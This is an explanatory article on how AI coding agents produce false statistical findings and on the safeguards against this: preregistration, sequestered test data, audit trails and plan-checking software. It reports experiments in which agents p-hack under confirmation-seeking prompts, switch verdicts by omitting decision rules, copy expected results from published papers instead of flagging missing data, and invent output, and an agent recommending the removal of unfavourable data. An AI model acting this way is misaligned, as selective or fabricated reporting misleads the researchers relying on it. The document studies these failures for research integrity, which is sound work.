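# Sequestered test data, preregistration and audit trails as safeguards for AI-run studies

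## How competent analysis produces false findings

An AI agent is a language model that writes and runs code, reads the output and decides what to do next. Given a dataset and a broad question, an agent can pick the hypothesis, clean the data, choose the statistical test and write the report. An AI-run study is one in which an agent makes most of those choices. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that work that once took an analyst weeks now takes minutes. An agent can therefore run hundreds of analyses on one dataset and report the one that looks best. That result may be a false finding, meaning a reported effect that does not exist in the population studied.

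Researchers have proposed three safeguards against false findings. Preregistration is a time-stamped public record of hypotheses and methods, made before anyone can see the results. Sequestered data are held by someone else, out of the analyst's reach, for a final test. An audit trail records every analysis attempted, in order, with its code and result. Clinical trials, psychology, economics, physics and genetics already use versions of these safeguards, because false findings are older than AI and don't require dishonesty. Fairly simple probability explains how an analyst who makes only defensible choices can still report effects that do not exist.

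### p-values and power

Most statistical tests start from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, for example that a drug and a placebo lead to the same rate of recovery. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and the rest of the statistical model hold. By convention, researchers call a p-value below 0.05 statistically significant and report an effect. When the null hypothesis is true, a sound test still gives p < 0.05 one time in twenty, and each such result is a false positive.

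The threshold, α, is the error rate a researcher accepts for a single test chosen in advance, not the probability that a given finding is false. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, warned against reading a p-value as the probability that a hypothesis is true or that chance alone produced the data.

The share of findings that are false also depends on power, the probability that a test detects an effect that exists. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, with 80% power and a 5% significance threshold. It tests each hypothesis only once and does not search for significant results. On average, it detects 8 of the 10 real effects and gets false positives for 4.5 of the 90 false hypotheses, so more than a third of its significant results are false. With 30% power, it detects only 3 real effects alongside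 the same 4.5 false positives, so most of its significant results are false.

### Many tests on one dataset

Now suppose that someone runs several tests where no effect exists. A single test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α. If m tests are independent, all of them avoid one with probability (1 − α)^m, and so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − α)^m.

If there are no real effects to find, the chance that at least one of 20 independent tests will be significant at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With five tests the chance is 23%, and with a hundred it is more than 99%. Statisticians call this rise multiplicity. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) gives the example of an automated system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight at the 0.05 level and finds about 100 significant results even though none of the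 hypotheses is true.

The probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests is the family-wise error rate. The Bonferroni correction limits it by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. If each of m tests has a probability α/m of a false positive, the probability that any of them produces one cannot exceed the sum, m × α/m = α, whether or not the tests are independent. For twenty tests, a threshold of 0.05 drops to 0.0025. The correction also reduces power. In a standard test, an effect large enough to give 80% power at 0.05 gives only about 41% at 0.0025.

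Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, thought that guarding against even one false positive often loses real findings needlessly. Someone who screens hundreds of chemicals for a possible drug can tolerate a few false leads among many good ones. They proposed controlling the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of reported discoveries that are false. Their procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with 0.05 × i/m. It finds the largest p-value that falls within its limit, then counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as discoveries.

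Their worked example is a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients, which compared the treatments on 15 cardiac and other events. Nine of the 15 p-values were below 0.05. Bonferroni's threshold, 0.05/15 = 0.0033, keeps only three (0.0001, 0.0004 and 0.0019), which concern allergic reactions and bleeding. Next in order is 0.0095, the p-value for deaths in hospital, on which the trial's authors had rested a claim of substantially lower mortality. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure its limit is 0.05 × 4/15 = 0.0133, so the mortality result survives. The next p-value, 0.0201, exceeds its limit of 0.0167, and all the later ones fail too. Whether the trial supports a claim about saved lives therefore depends on which kind of error the reader wants to limit. (Later methods extend false discovery control to hypotheses that arrive one at a time.)

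### Choices that nobody counts as tests

Both corrections depend on m, the number of tests, which is unclear in ordinary research. An analyst usually has one hypothesis and makes a series of small decisions about how to test it. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) looked through about 30 articles in a psychology journal to see how researchers discarded reaction times that were "too fast". Some dropped the fastest 2.5%, some dropped anything more than two standard deviations from the mean, and others used a cut-off of 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is wrong, but five decisions with five justifiable options each allow 5^5 = 3,125 different analyses, an example from the textbook chapter *Preregistration*.

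Specification search means trying several defensible analyses of the same data and choosing among them after seeing the results. It is usually called p-hacking when the choice favours significant results, deliberately or not. To measure its effect, Simmons and colleagues generated 15,000 random samples with no real effect, each starting with two groups of 20 observations, and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses reached p < 0.05.

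| What the simulated analyst was free to do | Samples with a false positive |
|---|---|
| Test two related outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one, or not | 12.6% |
| Outcomes and extra observations together | 14.4% |
| The same, plus gender | 30.9% |
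| All four freedoms | 60.7% |

Each of these freedoms looks mild on its own, but together they make a false positive more likely than not. Even with a stricter threshold of 0.01, the combined false-positive rate is 21.5%. Testing two outcomes and their average produces a false positive less often than the 14.3% expected from three independent tests, because the three results tend to rise and fall together. Testing after every new observation is worse than many researchers assume. An analyst who starts with 10 observations per group and tests again after each additional observation per group, up to 50, gets a false positive 22% of the time.

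The same article contains a real experiment with an impossible result. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control song, and those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger by their dates of birth (p = 0.040). These numbers were all true, but according to the full account, 34 students took part, and the researchers had dropped a third song, looked at the results after roughly every 10 participants, and collected ten further measures. The result also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father; without that adjustment, p was 0.33.

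Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated 12 p-hacking strategies at several sample sizes and found that larger samples rarely protected against false positives when no effect existed. This follows from the definition of the p-value, which falls below 0.05 in 5% of tests of a true null hypothesis at any sample size. Choosing among ten unrelated outcomes produced false positives about 40% of the time, as expected from ten independent tests. Stefan and Schönbrodt deliberately kept their scenarios modest, assuming that researchers do not automate the search with a script and know only a few methods for each step. Neither assumption suits an AI agent. *Learnings and Pitfalls*, a report on AI-assisted product experiments, points out that the time analysts needed used to limit the search and no longer does.

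It is less clear how far p-hacking has distorted the published record. Head, Holman and colleagues (2015), in *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, used text-mining to show that it is widespread. But they judged its effect weak relative to the real effects being measured, and doubted that it had drastically changed the conclusions of meta-analyses, which pool many studies of one question. This is somewhat reassuring for well-studied questions, but much less so for a single study of a new question, which is what an agent looking for discoveries will tend to produce.

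### One test can be enough

In the simulations, the analyst runs several tests and reports one. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that error rates rise even when the analyst runs only one test, if the data influenced the choice of test. Write y for the data and φ for all the choices that define an analysis, such as exclusions, coding, control variables and subgroups. If φ is fixed beforehand, the test is T(y; φ) and its p-value is valid. Someone who fishes computes T for many values of φ and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken think most researchers instead compute T(y; φ(y)), a single test whose details would have been different if the data had been different.

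Suppose a study compares two treatments in equal numbers of men and women, and the treatments do not differ in either sex. The researcher sees a larger gap between the averages among the women, thinks of a good reason why women should respond more, and tests only the women. Although the researcher runs only one test, this procedure yields a significant result whenever either sex would have shown one, so its false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, nearly double the nominal 5%. Real studies involve many more choices like this. Gelman and Loken imagine an experiment on whether Democrats and Republicans do better at mathematics when a problem mentions health care or the military. The theory would fit an effect only in men (men are more ideological) or only in women (women are more sensitive to context).

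Some researchers whose work drew this criticism have replied that they had a specific hypothesis all along. One pair, who reported that women at peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink, said they had tested only that prediction. Gelman and Loken accept this, but reply that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. A result for red alone or pink alone would also have counted as support. The pair could also have chosen different days to compare. They compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, while another study in the same journal that year compared days 7–14 with days 17–25.

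A p-value depends on data that might have arisen but did not, so anyone who relies on one has to say how they would have analyzed those data. Faulting people for analyses they never ran may seem unfair, and Gelman and Loken admit that it sounds paradoxical. They have some sympathy with researchers who would rather answer "we found what we found", but that answer means giving up the claim that chance would produce such a result less than 5% of the time.

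Researchers cannot apply a Bonferroni correction to analyses that they might have run but didn't. Simmons and colleagues rejected the correction as a remedy for a similar reason. They added that without an exact rule for each kind of flexibility, researchers would also have flexibility in choosing the correction.

Fresh data avoid the counting problem. A holdout is part of the data that the analyst sets aside during the search and uses only to test what the search selected. One fixed test on data that had no part in the selection has a 5% chance of detecting an effect that doesn't exist, however long the search was. Setting data aside again reduces power, and a test with 80% power on the full sample has about 51% on half of it. The holdout also protects against false findings only while it stays unseen. Statistical theory shows that repeated analysis of one dataset can fit its noise even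 when no single step looks unsound, and *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) applies this result to agents. Gelman and Loken describe a team of psychologists who found a large, significant link between political attitudes and perceptual judgment, then repeated the study before publishing, on a large new sample with the analysis fixed. The team estimated that the repeat had over 99% power, but its p-value was 0.59.

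### Four sources of false findings

Discussions of p-hacking often treat four practices as one, though they call for different remedies. Specification search, already described, happens during analysis. Selective reporting happens in the write-up, when the researcher leaves out analyses or outcomes that did not give the desired result. Either can occur alone. A researcher who tries forty specifications and reports all forty has searched but has not reported selectively. Selective reporting can also occur without a search, as when a researcher measures ten planned outcomes by a fixed method and publishes only two.

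A researcher may also present a hypothesis found in the data as if it had come first. In *HARKing*, Kerr (1998) named this "hypothesizing after the results are known". *The Costs of HARKing* compares it to shooting at a barn wall, painting targets around the holes and claiming to be a good shot. Stefan and Schönbrodt distinguish HARKing from p-hacking, in which the researcher keeps the hypothesis and adjusts the analysis to support it.

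Finally, researchers and journals may leave whole studies unpublished because their results were null. In *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results*, Robert Rosenthal described the extreme case, in which journals are filled with the 5% of studies that are false positives while the other 95% stay in file drawers. The literature would then be wrong even if every published study were faultless by itself, with one planned test honestly reported.

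Preregistration targets specification search and HARKing, because a dated plan shows which analyses and predictions came before the results. A public register also records unpublished studies. Sequestered data also target specification search and HARKing. The agent may search and revise its hypothesis freely, but the claim must then pass a test on data the agent could not consult. An audit trail targets selective reporting, since readers can compare the published analysis with all the others, and it also addresses the file drawer problem if it covers abandoned studies. Wasserstein and Lazar call for much the same disclosure, covering every hypothesis explored and every p-value computed. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agreed but thought this insufficient, because a valid p-value also depends on the analyses that researchers would have run on different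 data, and a log records only the analyses they did run.

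## How AI agents select results when they analyse data

Researchers can restart an AI agent as often as they like to see what it would have done with different data or instructions, which they can't do with a human. In 2026 several groups gave agents the same data and the same question dozens or hundreds of times, changing the model or a few sentences of the prompt (the written instructions), and recorded the effect on the results. Agents also make plain mistakes, such as writing faulty code or inventing numbers, but selecting results can mislead even when every calculation is right.

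### Different answers to the same question

In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) ran 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 100 with the model Sonnet 4.6 and 50 with Opus 4.6. They put no pressure on the agents. Each copy worked alone on ten years of trading records for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed.

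All 150 agents found that the gap between the best buying and selling prices had narrowed, and their estimates were similar. But the 90 agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew about 6% a year, while the 60 that counted shares found that it fell nearly 5% a year. Both are normal ways to measure volume, and the question did not specify one.

Some of these choices depended on the model. To judge whether the market had become more efficient, 87 of the 100 Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which measures whether one price change helps predict the next. All 50 Opus agents used the variance ratio, which compares price swings over long and short intervals. A user who picked Opus over Sonnet was therefore also picking a statistical method, probably without knowing it.

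Gao and Xiao then tried to bring the agents together. Written criticism from AI reviewers barely changed the spread of estimates. Showing each agent the five top-rated reports had a much larger effect: where agents converged on a measure, the range holding the middle half of their estimates shrank by 80–99%, and 62 of the 87 autocorrelation agents switched to the variance ratio. On two of the six hypotheses the spread grew, because the reports introduced new methods that only some agents took up. Gao and Xiao describe the convergence as imitation, so agreement among agents that have read the same examples says little about whether they are right. (In a trial run without isolation, agents could also read each other's reports. The researchers sealed them off from one another for the real experiment.)

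A person who wanted a particular answer could keep running the agent until it gave that answer, though none of these agents was looking for one. If each new run were a random draw from Gao and Xiao's agents, 40% of which reported falling volume, five runs would have a 92% chance of producing at least one report of a decline. At the median cost of $3.17 a run, five runs would cost about $16.

### When the user wants a significant result

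In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would carry out the search themselves. They gave Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the data from four published political science papers that had found little or no effect. Their eight prompts combined two ways of framing the research with four rising levels of pressure. They ran each prompt ten times on each paper with each agent, for a total of 640 sessions.

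Balani and Panda (2026) found in *Reporting Under Pressure* that both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary prompts, and even when the user explicitly asked for significant results, which the agents refused to provide, calling it scientific misconduct. They complied when a prompt described the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty. Asked how large the effect could be under different assumptions, the agents systematically tried alternative specifications and reported inflated estimates. The inflation was greater where the research design left more room for choice.

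This weakness is hard to remove by training agents to refuse, because the request resembles good practice. Careful researchers run many specifications to see how much a result depends on their choices, and they report the whole range. Someone who wants to report only the upper end of that range can use the same code. The estimates may also have stayed stable under direct pressure partly because the published null results were well known, and an agent trained on text that includes a null result may be more likely to reproduce it.

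Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, saw less resistance. They ran four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 Coder 480B and Qwen3 235B) nearly 5,000 times on three datasets, which covered football referees and players' skin colour, a randomized trial of AI help for programmers, and American election surveys. Unlike Gao and Xiao, they told each agent exactly which quantity to estimate, but the agent still made choices such as how to clean the data, which control variables to use and what form the model should take. They also gave each agent one of five personas. The three mildest described the hypothesis as implausible, described it as plausible, or took no view. The other two told the agent to look for specifications that supported the hypothesis, and the stronger of these openly encouraged p-hacking.

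The share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported was higher with the most confirmation-seeking persona than with the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the election data and 66 points on the programming trial. The share rose in all four models. Calling a hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference, so most of the increase came from telling the agent to search for confirmation.

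A separate copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models under test, audited every run and rejected about a third for faults such as invented output or estimating the wrong quantity. It rejected 57% of runs under the strongest persona and 23% under the neutral one. The auditor evidently caught some of the damage, but the persona still shifted the results among the runs that passed, since an agent can pick a methodologically acceptable analysis because of the answer it gives.

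In everyday use, the pressure to select results may come from ordinary colleagues. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps staff at Meta interpret product experiments. In a number of sessions it recommended p-hacking, such as dropping the readings from unfavourable days. Some users asked whether any seven-day period was significant, or whether they could find a valid reason to remove a particular date, and occasionally they succeeded. The agent's model does no calculations and only decides which procedures to run, while fixed, tested code produces every number in the tables and charts of its reports. This design prevents arithmetic errors but does not stop the agent or its users from selecting favourable results.

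Telling a model to be sceptical can also distort its conclusions. Balani and Panda gave a model short summaries of statistical results, with no data to search, and collected 480 interpretations. When they told it to be brutally critical of a real and consistent effect, it wrongly cast doubt on the effect in 29 of 30 responses. When they told it to look hard for significance in a study too small to settle the question, it treated the study as good evidence of no effect in all 30 responses, rather than inventing an effect. An AI judge scored the responses, so the exact rates should be treated with some caution. Still, telling an agent to be sceptical in order to prevent false findings may lead it to dismiss real ones.

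### Estimates and verdicts

A report can also mislead when its estimates are sound but its conclusion does not follow from them. The best evidence of this comes from human analysts. In *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 research teams the same international survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Their conclusions also matched their own results only loosely, as the share of a team's tests that favoured the hypothesis explained about a third of the variation in conclusions.

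Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT 5.5) the same task 20 times each. They separated the work into two stages: choices about measures, countries and statistical models produce the estimates, and a decision rule then turns the estimates into a verdict. For example, a rule might count the hypothesis as supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant.

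With a neutral prompt, the agents' estimates looked broadly like those of 20 human teams drawn at random from the original study.

| | Average number of estimates per team or run | No significant effect | Significant negative effect | Significant positive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 16 | 58.5% | 22.1% | 19.4% |
| Codex | 18 | 60.8% | 23.4% | 15.8% |
| Claude Code | 53 | 76.8% | 19.3% | 3.8% |

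Each agent began by writing a research design. Claude Code then ran 2.6 times as many specifications as its design implied, while human teams ran 1.8 times as many as they had registered. On average, Codex ran as many as it had planned, though individual runs ranged from 2 specifications to 58.

Alizadeh and colleagues gave the agents the outlook of a researcher who opposed immigration. The agents changed their methods, but their verdicts and overall estimates did not shift. Human analysts may be more influenced by their own views. A re-analysis of the 73 teams found that researchers' prior views were associated with their choice of models and their conclusions, although the original study had found little connection between beliefs and results.

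When Claude Code was explicitly told to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the distribution of its estimates hardly moved, but the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. The agent did this mainly by leaving out the decision rule rather than adopting a more lenient one. Anyone who only compared its coefficients with those from the neutral runs would have found nothing wrong. A reader with all the estimates and a rule fixed beforehand could have overturned the verdict. The result comes from one agent and one research question, so it shows that an agent's verdicts can change while its estimates stay almost the same, but not how often this happens.

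Knowing the published result can also bias what an agent reports. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) asked agents to repeat published analyses from the original data and code. Ten of the 221 items were impossible because some of the material was missing. Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) recognized this every time. When the researchers also supplied the published article, Claude Code recognized only 63% of the impossible items and Codex 90%. The agents tended to take the expected number from the article and present it as their own result.

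### Where the experiments disagree

These experiments conflict on whether a plain request for a favourable result changes the numbers. Such a request did not change them in Asher and colleagues' sessions. In Bertran and colleagues' runs, open encouragement to p-hack raised support for the hypothesis in every model. Alizadeh and colleagues found that the verdict changed but the estimates did not. When asked for a compelling finding, with no mention of p-hacking, the four newer agents in *Inference after coding agents* reported significant results on 54–98% of simulated datasets that had no real effects.

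The results probably conflict partly because the agents had to submit different things. Alizadeh and colleagues collected every estimate in a run, often dozens, so an agent that favoured some of them could change its conclusion but not the full distribution. When an agent must submit a single finding, its preference affects the reported number. The experiments also used different models and differently worded requests, and none varied all three factors together, so it is hard to say how much each one matters.

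The experiments also differ in how varied the agents' methods were. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a straight-line trend over time, and none used the year-on-year comparisons common among human teams on a similar task. On the immigration question, Codex's methods were as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code's were more varied. This may be because instructions to test six hypotheses about change over time suggest one obvious method, while a loose question about public attitudes does not.

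Newer models have since replaced most of those in these experiments, so the percentages will date quickly. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) gives a reason not to assume that better models will solve the problem. It distinguishes a model's ability to reach a correct conclusion from the stability of that conclusion when irrelevant cues change, and a model can improve at the first while remaining easy to sway.

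### What differs from human p-hacking

Cost is the most obvious difference. Gao and Xiao's experiment, 450 runs over three stages, cost $1,558. They compare it with a study in which 164 human teams tested similar hypotheses. That study took roughly 27 person-years of work, worth about $2.7 million at an annual salary of $100,000.

Prompts are a new way for bias to enter an analysis. Researchers can save and publish an agent's instructions, whereas a human analyst's hopes are hard to observe. But an article need not include the instructions, and a reader who sees only the code cannot tell whether the agent was asked a neutral question or encouraged to find support for a hypothesis. Bertran and colleagues therefore want researchers to disclose their prompts as fully as their code and data.

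Agents can also start each run with no memory of earlier ones, as they did in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiments. A person who has tried twenty specifications usually remembers doing so, and a co-author or an investigator can ask about it. If someone runs an agent eleven times and keeps only the last report, that report can be a full and accurate account of its own run without mentioning the other ten. Only a log kept outside the agent can reveal them, and the person who launched the runs may be the one who selected the result.

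Finished papers are limited evidence of how AI agents search for results, because they cannot show which analyses an agent ran and dropped before writing. The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project, at the Social Catalyst Lab, uses AI agents to write complete economics papers that estimate the effects of policies from real data, without human guidance. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* describes how the economist Scott Cunningham collected 651 of these papers with Claude Code and sent them to OpenAI's system for analysis. The title of his post is about whether the agents p-hack, but he was mainly interested in the rhetoric agents use to match what they predict human readers expect. The papers are good material for studying that rhetoric, and they could also show whether p-values bunch just below 0.05.

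As long as the same model remains available, researchers can reset an AI agent and see what it selects when the data or the prompt change. This lets them study the analyses that worried Gelman and Loken, which were never run but would have been if the data had been different. Bertran and colleagues suggest making this routine, so that a study reports the distribution of results from many AI analysts instead of the result from one.

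Such a distribution is easy to misread. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Jessica Hullman (2026) asked Claude Code to reproduce one of her own studies and then vary the main analytic decisions. It worked far faster than she or a student could have, but summarized the outcome as the proportion of specifications that gave significant results. Hullman objects that specifications are not random draws from any population, so this proportion has no clear meaning. If 90% of runs agree, the cause may be a real effect or a habit of the model, like the one that led all 50 Opus agents to use the variance ratio.

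## The case for fixing the analysis plan in advance

Preregistration is meant to solve the problem Gelman and Loken described, in which the data influence the choice of test. *The Preregistration Revolution*, by Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, is a standard defence of the practice. They distinguish prediction, which tests an idea on data that played no part in forming it, from postdiction, which explains data already seen. Science needs both, but significance tests work only for prediction.

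If researchers write the plan before they see the data, they will run the same analysis whatever the data show. The stated error rate then holds, after an ordinary correction for the number of planned tests.

Nosek and colleagues think even honest researchers need a written plan, because people who know a result tend to believe they expected it. Their example is a biomedical researcher who predicts that a treatment will improve health, measures five outcomes, finds a benefit in one and sincerely decides that this was the outcome that mattered. An AI agent's account of what it set out to test is no better as evidence, since the agent may also give it after seeing the results.

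Preregistration allows exploration, as long as the researcher labels the unplanned analyses. It does not fix a bad plan. Someone could register a rule to try one exclusion after another until p falls below 0.05, and the result would be worthless, although anyone who read the plan could see why. Nosek and colleagues called the case for preregistration strong in theory but conceded that experiments had not yet shown preregistered findings to be more reproducible. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) found that the share of positive results was no lower in 193 preregistered psychology studies than in 193 related studies that were not preregistered.

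### What each kind of plan fixes

A basic registration mainly fixes the outcomes. US law requires registration for clinical trials, and by 2005 the main committee of medical journal editors had made it a condition of publication. When Nosek and colleagues wrote, the rules for trials required researchers to name their primary and secondary outcomes but not to give a full analysis plan. Readers can therefore use the registration to detect a swapped main outcome, but they may not be able to tell if a researcher chose the control variables after seeing the results. The registry dates and preserves the entry, but it is up to reviewers and readers to check that the published article matches it.

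A pre-analysis plan goes further and sets out which observations to exclude, how to combine the measures, which variables to control for and which test to run. *A call for preregistration of in vitro research*, which concerns laboratory work outside living organisms, lists changes that such a plan prevents once the results are in, such as switching the control group or the test, adding replicates and transforming the data.

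Researchers cannot foresee everything. Nosek and colleagues imagine a researcher who plans to test 100 infants but recruits only 60, some of whom fall asleep, and whose plan covers neither problem. She can amend the plan without harm if she has not yet seen the outcomes. If she has, she can still report the change so that readers can judge it against the rest of the plan. She could also have registered a decision tree that specifies one test if the measurements are roughly normally distributed and another if they are not. Her choice of test would then depend on the data, but the rule would be fixed beforehand, so a statistician could work out the error rate of the whole procedure.

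In both of these forms the researcher usually writes the plan alone. A Registered Report adds outside review before the study begins. *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes two stages. In the first, researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, and reviewers can demand changes. If the journal approves, it grants in-principle acceptance, a commitment to publish whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan and interpret the results fairly. The researchers then register the approved protocol, do the research and submit the complete article. In the second stage, reviewers check whether the researchers kept to the protocol and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Reviewers may not reopen the hypotheses or methods, and the editor may not reject the article because of its results.

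This removes much of the motive for p-hacking as well as the opportunity, since a null result gets published too. Some journals offer a weaker variant in which the authors already have their results but reviewers and editors don't see them. This protects against a journal's preference for positive findings, but Chambers and Tzavella point out that it does not prevent p-hacking, since the authors could have chosen their analysis after seeing the data.

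### Plans that software enforces

An AI agent may produce hundreds of plans in a day, too many for human reviewers to check. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, built a system that uses code to check plans from agents that analyse brain scans. A language model first turns a research question into a plan in a fixed, machine-readable format. For the claim that Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus, a brain region, the plan specifies the measurement, the two groups, the expected direction and the variables to adjust for (age, sex, the volume inside the skull, site and scanner). It also specifies one dataset for discovery, another for replication, and the number of comparisons the agent will make, in this case one.

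Before the system reads any outcome data, it locks the plan and computes the plan's cryptographic hash, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one character of the plan. Ordinary code then runs the analysis. The language model may summarize the results, but the system discards any number in the summary that differs from the record. Five fixed rules, called gates, determine whether the agent may report the claim.

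| Gate | A claim passes if |
|---|---|
| Search history and multiplicity | The effect is still significant after correction for every test |
| Measured confounds | No site, scanner, field-strength or software difference linked to the predictor is missing from the model |
| Power | The design had at least an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect |
| Analytic stability | At least 60% of the alternative analyses agree |
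| Replication | The effect has the same direction and p < 0.05 in every replication dataset |

The first gate uses the largest of three counts: the tests declared in the plan, the tests recorded in the agent's log and the tests the code ran. If an agent declares one comparison but runs forty, a claim about a single brain measure must therefore reach p ≤ 0.05/40 = 0.00125. Users choose one of three standards before seeing results. Screen applies the first two gates, Replicate adds replication, and Full applies all five gates.

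Wei and colleagues tested the system on a benchmark of 489 claims that a computer can check against real brain data. In 150 of these, the controls, they planted a flaw, such as an uncorrected search through many tests or randomly shuffled diagnoses, so a sound method should reject all of them. Other claims had either support in the published literature or evidence against them. The table compares the three standards with four other ways of deciding what to report. Its two literature columns use claims about single brain measures.

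| Method | Flawed controls accepted (of 150) | Literature-supported claims accepted (of 31) | Literature-unsupported claims accepted (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule adapted from another system, VERITAS | 38% | 65% | 40% |
| One language model as judge | 29% | 55% | 20% |
| p < 0.05 in every dataset | 28% | 52% | 13% |
| Panel of three language-model reviewers | 23% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM, Screen | 3% | 61% | 40% |
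| CONFIRM, Replicate | 1% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM, Full | 0% | 48% | 13% |

On the literature claims, Full did no better than the panel. It did better on the controls, mostly on those in which the patients and healthy volunteers came largely from different scanning sites, so scanner differences could be mistaken for brain differences. The four other methods accepted 79–100% of these controls, and the language models did so even though they had been shown how strongly site was linked to diagnosis. When Wei and colleagues removed the confound gate from Full, the share of controls it accepted rose by 24 percentage points. Removing the multiplicity check made no difference.

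This is good evidence that fixed rules catch a known confound better than a language model's judgement does. It is much weaker evidence for fixing the plan in advance, because all seven methods judged results from the same prespecified analyses. Wei and colleagues also designed the controls to break the requirements that the gates check, which favours CONFIRM.

The strictness can also block true claims. On a larger set that included claims about patterns across the whole brain, Full withheld 59% of the 51 claims that the literature supports. Of those withheld, 87% failed to replicate in the independent dataset, and Wei and colleagues conclude that these effects do not hold in their data under a prespecified analysis. Some may be false findings, but a real effect can also miss p < 0.05 if the replication sample is too small, so the withheld claims are probably a mixture of false findings and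 real effects.

Wei and colleagues also let the system write and run 289 plans, of which Full confirmed 74. They could retest 65 of the confirmed claims and 144 of the withheld ones on data not used for the first verdict. Only 25% of the retested confirmed claims passed Full again, against 3% of the withheld ones. The 25% figure is low partly because samples were small, and 22 of the confirmed claims failed only for lack of statistical power. On the replication gate alone, 63% of the confirmed claims passed, against 15% of the withheld ones. The first verdict therefore helped predict which claims would replicate, but more than a third of the retested claims that had passed every gate did not replicate in new data.

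The system can also let an agent revise a withheld claim, with a correction that grows with every attempt. In one case, it withheld the claim that a fluid-filled part of the brain grows with age because the model left out the version of the scan-processing software, which was linked to participants' ages. The agent added the software version, and the revised claim passed on both the original data and data kept out of the search. However, in a run that began with 215 withheld claims, 70 revisions passed every gate on the data used for the search. Of those that Wei and colleagues could test on fresh data, only 17% passed.

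### When the measuring instrument is a language model

Researchers increasingly use language models to produce data, for instance by having them sort thousands of texts into categories or take the place of human volunteers in an experiment. The choice of prompt and model can then shape the result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number seen beforehand. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and data handling. Vaccaro's registration template therefore fixes the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the settings and the treatment of refusals. It also requires researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, because they may have kept a prompt after fifteen trials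 because it gave the expected answer.

That last requirement relies on the researcher's word. A language model is always available, so anyone can try many prompts, keep the one that works, and then register it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering for a model that has not been released yet. The researcher settles the procedure on current models, registers it with precise criteria for eligible future models, and runs the deciding analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. Because only the developer can run that model before its release, other researchers cannot tune their prompts to it before registering.

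Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, was written by a human or an AI. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. In the full dataset, that was the second day half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a combination as a successful hack if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or to pick the second day at least 53% of the time. When they moved each successful hack to the next model released, 17 of 23 (73.9%) failed on the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) failed on the diaries.

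They also followed their own protocol. They registered on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven combinations had produced a false effect on the previous model, GPT 5.4, and six of them did not produce it on Grok. The one that did was a diary prompt run with the randomness setting turned up. With that combination, GPT 5.4 picked the second day 54% of the time and Grok picked it 57.9% of the time.

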